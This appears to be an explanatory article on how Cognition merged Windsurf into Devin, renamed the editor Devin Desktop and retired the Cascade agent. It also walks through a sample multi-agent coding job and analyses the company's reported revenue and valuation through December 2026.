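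## How Windsurf became part of Devin

The two companies wanted developers to plan a job in Windsurf, hand parts of it to several Devins and combine the results in the same window. Wang told his staff in July 2025 that developers would do the hardest parts themselves, using Tab and Cascade. In their announcement video, Wu and Wang said they would first build Devin into Windsurf's editor, according to VentureBeat. This integration took nine months.

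### From the plan to Windsurf 2.0

Cognition began with smaller additions to Windsurf, including DeepWiki, its tool for explaining unfamiliar code. Developers can click a function's name in the editor to read what the function does. DeepWiki gave Windsurf's users some of Devin's ability to analyze a codebase, but it doesn't write code.

By February 2026, Wu expected the Windsurf editor to move away from files of code over the next one to two years, according to TBPN Digest's *Cognition's Scott Wu* (2026), an interview summary. Developers would instead work on specifications and design documents in plain English and review how the system behaved.

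Cognition released Windsurf 2.0 on 15 April 2026. *Devin in Windsurf* (Cognition, 2026) says the company based the design on the difference between local and cloud agents. A local agent such as Cascade runs on the developer's computer and stops when the laptop closes, while Devin runs on a remote machine and can keep working for hours. In Windsurf 2.0, a developer could work out a plan locally, send it to Devin with one click, and later review the resulting pull request in the same editor.

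### The new name

Seven weeks later, on 2 June, Cognition renamed the editor Devin Desktop and made the Agent Command Center its opening screen. Windsurf 2.0 had introduced this board, which shows all of a user's agents, as a secondary view. Wu and Wang (2026), in *Devin Desktop and the multi-agent future of software engineering*, argued that engineers' work was "shifting towards agent management". Cognition kept the editor because some jobs still need a person to inspect the code and make the final change by hand.

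Cognition also had a commercial reason. Its *Devin Desktop FAQ* said the company was bringing all its products under the Devin brand and expected developers to spend more than 90% of their days in the new app. Customers on older Windsurf enterprise plans still had to buy the cloud version of Devin separately, and the new opening screen showed it to them whenever they opened the app.

Two days before the change, Huxiu's *Cognition AI完成超10亿美元融资，估值达260亿美元* (2026) had praised Cognition for offering both an editor that developers control and an agent that works alone. It contrasted this with Google's Antigravity, a coding tool that had just switched from an editor to a screen for managing agents, and warned that Google might run into the same problems as early versions of Devin. Cognition then made much the same switch, though it kept a full editor behind the board.

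Devin Desktop also supports the Agent Client Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to editors, so competitors' agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Agent, can run in it and appear on the same board, according to Cognition's *Windsurf is now Devin Desktop* (2026). A team that prefers Codex for some jobs can therefore stay in Cognition's app, where Devin is the default.

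### One job in Devin Desktop

Suppose an online shop wants to show prices in euros as well as dollars. Its developer opens Devin Desktop and sees a Kanban board, where each card is one agent's session and each column is a stage of the work. The developer creates a Space for the euro project, which keeps its sessions, files and pull requests together and lets the agents share what they learn.

The developer first asks Devin Local, the agent that replaced Cascade, for a plan. Devin Local works on the files on the developer's own computer and has a planning mode for settling an approach before any code changes. Here it proposes storing a currency with each price, converting the total at checkout, updating 60 product pages and adding tests.

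The developer sends the product pages to Devin Cloud because the work is dull and easy to check. Devin Cloud is the original Devin, which sets up its own remote machine, edits the pages and runs the tests there. The rule for rounding converted prices is riskier because a one-cent error would affect every order, so the developer writes it in the editor, with Tab suggesting how to complete lines.

Meanwhile, Devin Local writes the checkout tests in a worktree, a second working copy of the project, so its edits stay separate from the developer's unfinished ones. The developer's settings determine which actions it can take without asking. According to Cognition's *Devin Local*, an optional sandbox also restricts the files it can change and the websites it can reach. Devin Local can pass parts of the job to subagents, which are additional agents with their own conversations.

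If the developer now closes the laptop and goes to lunch, Devin Local stops, but Devin Cloud keeps working and has a pull request ready when the developer returns. The developer reads the changes in the editor, spots two pages that still show a dollar sign, has Devin Local fix them and approves the rest.

This is very close to what Wang described in July 2025, except that Cascade has gone.

### What users kept and lost

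The editor changed little. Extensions, keyboard shortcuts and settings carried over in an ordinary update, and plans and prices stayed the same, as Real Python's *Devin Desktop* confirms. Windsurf's plugin for JetBrains, a rival family of code editors, kept the Windsurf name. Some of the app's files are still stored in a folder called ".codeium", after the product the company sold before Windsurf.

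Cognition also continued SWE, a line of AI models for software engineering that Windsurf had started in May 2025. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026) reports that SWE-1.6 had become the most used model in Windsurf, and the company released SWE-1.7 in July 2026. It is unclear how much of Windsurf's research remains in these newer models. They may retain little besides the name, because Google had hired the researchers and Cognition dates the start of its own model training programme to 2026.

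The windsurf.com address now redirects to Devin's site, although older enterprise customers still used it to log in at the time of the change. The new name also caused trouble for some companies' IT departments. Many block any program they haven't approved, and approval for "Windsurf" didn't necessarily cover "Devin". Cognition had warned customers to update their lists of approved programs before 2 June.

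The biggest loss was Cascade, Windsurf's old agent. Cognition told users in its FAQ that "Nothing is getting removed", but further down it said Cascade would last only through July. The launch announcement gave an earlier end date, 1 July, and Business Tech Navigator later reported that Cascade had ended that day. Some enterprise customers may have kept it longer, since Cognition told them to arrange the move with their account managers, and its documentation still describes a setting for turning Cascade off.

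Cognition rewrote Devin Local from scratch and says it uses up to 30% fewer tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. But it was still in preview at the June launch, and Cognition acknowledged in the FAQ that its handling of memories (notes the agent keeps about a project) and workflows (saved sequences of instructions) was limited. Cognition soon added a wizard, described in its *Devin Local Agent*, to transfer both. Users who had built their routines around Cascade had about four weeks to rebuild them.

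One of the angriest responses came from the blog NativeFirst (2026), whose writer complained that the editor had become "a tab you click into when the agents need help". That description of the opening screen is fair, and people who had chosen Windsurf for its editor had reason to be annoyed. The writer also mourned Cascade as a private tool that kept code on the user's machine. This complaint is less convincing, because Cascade ran locally but often relied on models such as Claude, which run on remote servers, and Devin Local also runs on the user's machine. Cognition still develops a separate IDE mode for people who prefer the editor. An October update gave that mode access to Devin Cloud, according to Releasebot's *Devin Desktop Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

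There is little independent evidence of how well the combined product works. In the best-known outside test of Devin, the research company Answer.AI gave it 20 real engineering tasks over a month. Huxiu reports that Devin completed 3 and failed 14, with 3 inconclusive, and that testers couldn't predict which tasks it would fail. But the test took place before the purchase, and AI models have improved greatly since. The companies that praised Devin Desktop in the launch announcement, such as Nvidia and Modal, were helping Cognition develop it.

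Devin Desktop's usage is also hard to measure from outside. Amplifying's *Cursor vs Windsurf (now Devin Desktop)* attributes 1.1 million public code contributions to Cursor, the editor's main rival, but reports no way to identify those made with Devin Desktop.

### Revenue and valuation

Cognition's sales are better documented, though nearly all the figures come from the company's own announcements.

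| Date | Annualized revenue | Valuation | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | $73 million from Devin, $82 million from Windsurf | $4 billion (Cognition before the purchase) | – |
| September 2025 | not disclosed | $10.2 billion | – |
| May 2026 | $492 million | $26 billion | about 53 |
| Early September 2026 | almost $900 million | $48 billion | about 53 |
| December 2026 | over $1.4 billion | $78 billion | about 56 |

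Cognition passed $1 billion on 25 September, between the dates in the last two rows (Cognition, 2026). The 2025 figures are ARR, while the 2026 figures are what Cognition calls "run-rate revenue". That usually means all the revenue from a recent month or quarter, scaled up to a year. It can include usage charges, which fall as soon as customers use less.

Cognition's valuation rose about as fast as its revenue from May 2026 onwards, so investors paid about the same price per dollar of revenue in September as in May (Dina, 2026, *Cognition hit $48bn without paying a higher multiple*). Built In's *Cognition Furthers Intense Growth Momentum With $400M Raise* lists a round at $9.8 billion a month before the September 2025 round at $10.2 billion. These were probably the same round, since $9.8 billion plus roughly $400 million of new money comes to $10.2 billion.

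Sources give different figures for Devin's revenue just before the purchase. In its September 2025 announcement, quoted by VentureBeat (2025), Cognition put Devin's ARR at $1 million in September 2024 and $73 million in June 2025. But The Next Web's *Cognition just raised $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation* uses a baseline of $37 million, which Huxiu dates to May 2025.

Both numbers could be right if, for example, the $37 million figure is from mid-May and the $73 million figure is from the end of June. Growing from $1 million to $73 million in nine months takes an average rise of about 61% a month, and at that pace revenue would go from $37 million to $73 million in about six weeks.

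The growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. Revenue of $492 million is about 13 times $37 million, but neither the $37 million nor the $73 million figure includes Windsurf. Revenue had roughly tripled from the two companies' combined $155 million by May 2026, which is still very fast growth for ten months.

Cognition told investors in September 2025 that its spending had exceeded its income by less than $20 million over its entire history. The Information's *Inside Cognition’s Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* has since reported heavy spending alongside rising sales. None of the revenue figures show how much Cognition pays for the models and computers it relies on.

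### How much Windsurf contributed

The purchase immediately more than doubled Cognition's ARR, from $73 million to $155 million. Cognition paid about three times Windsurf's ARR if the price was $250 million, the estimate VentureBeat reported, and slightly less if it was the podcast's figure of $220 million. Two months later, investors valued the combined company at between 50 and 66 times its ARR, depending on how much ARR had grown since July. At those multiples, Windsurf's $82 million would account for more than $4 billion of the new valuation. This overstates Windsurf's share, since investors were surely paying mostly for Devin's prospects, but even a small part of that $4 billion would have covered the price many times over.

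Enterprise growth seems to have slowed after the purchase, although TBPN Digest (2025) reports Wu as saying that it had accelerated. Cognition reported that combined enterprise ARR rose by 30% in the first seven weeks. Windsurf's enterprise revenue had been doubling every quarter before the sale, and at that pace it would have grown by about 45% in seven weeks without Cognition. Devin's ARR had been growing faster still. A slowdown is not very surprising, since Windsurf lost its founders and Cognition laid off some of its staff in this period, and the 30% rise suggests that few large customers left.

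The sales team may have mattered more over time. According to SiliconANGLE, Wu wrote that fewer than 5% of the two companies' enterprise customers overlapped. If he meant 5% of Windsurf's 350, its salespeople knew more than 330 companies that had not yet bought Devin. According to Sacra's *Cognition as Software Delivery Control Layer*, Cognition had until then grown mainly through customers who signed up for Devin on their own, and Windsurf brought larger contracts.

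Windsurf had also begun work on FedRAMP, the security approval that cloud services need to sell to US federal agencies. By May 2026 Cognition was listing the US Army and Navy as customers. It also named Infosys and Cognizant, two large IT contractors that use Devin in their work for clients. Selling through other firms had been Windsurf's approach. The timing is consistent with Windsurf's team having won these contracts, but Cognition hasn't said who did.

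Devin could win large customers without Windsurf. Wu said in September 2025 that a Latin American bank had increased its contract tenfold within eight or nine months of starting to use Devin, so the bank must have signed up several months before Cognition bought Windsurf.

The joint product explains less of the growth. Weekly use of Devin began rising sharply in March 2026, according to The Decoder, but users couldn't send work to Devin from Windsurf 2.0 until mid-April. In May, Cognition reported that Devin committed 89% of the company's engineers' code, up from 13% in December, and that local agents in Windsurf were responsible for the rest. Cognition's announcements of its September and December 2026 funding rounds attribute growth to Devin and don't mention Devin Desktop.

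Revenue also grew faster later, rising by about 12% a month between July 2025 and May 2026 and by 17% to 19% a month after that. If the purchase had been the main cause, the fastest growth would probably have come sooner. Better models are a more likely explanation, because they let companies trust Devin with longer jobs. But in February Wu gave some of the credit to smaller improvements, such as faster start-up and better testing of web apps.

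Other companies benefited from the same demand. Cursor reportedly reached $4 billion in annualized revenue without buying Windsurf, and The Information found revenue growing rapidly at several other companies that build products on AI models.

Cognition doesn't publish revenue by product, so Windsurf's current share is unknown. If Windsurf's revenue had stayed at its original $82 million, it would be about 6% of the December total, and if it had tripled, it would still be less than a fifth. Most of the growth since the purchase has therefore probably come from Devin sales, though former Windsurf salespeople may have made many of those sales.
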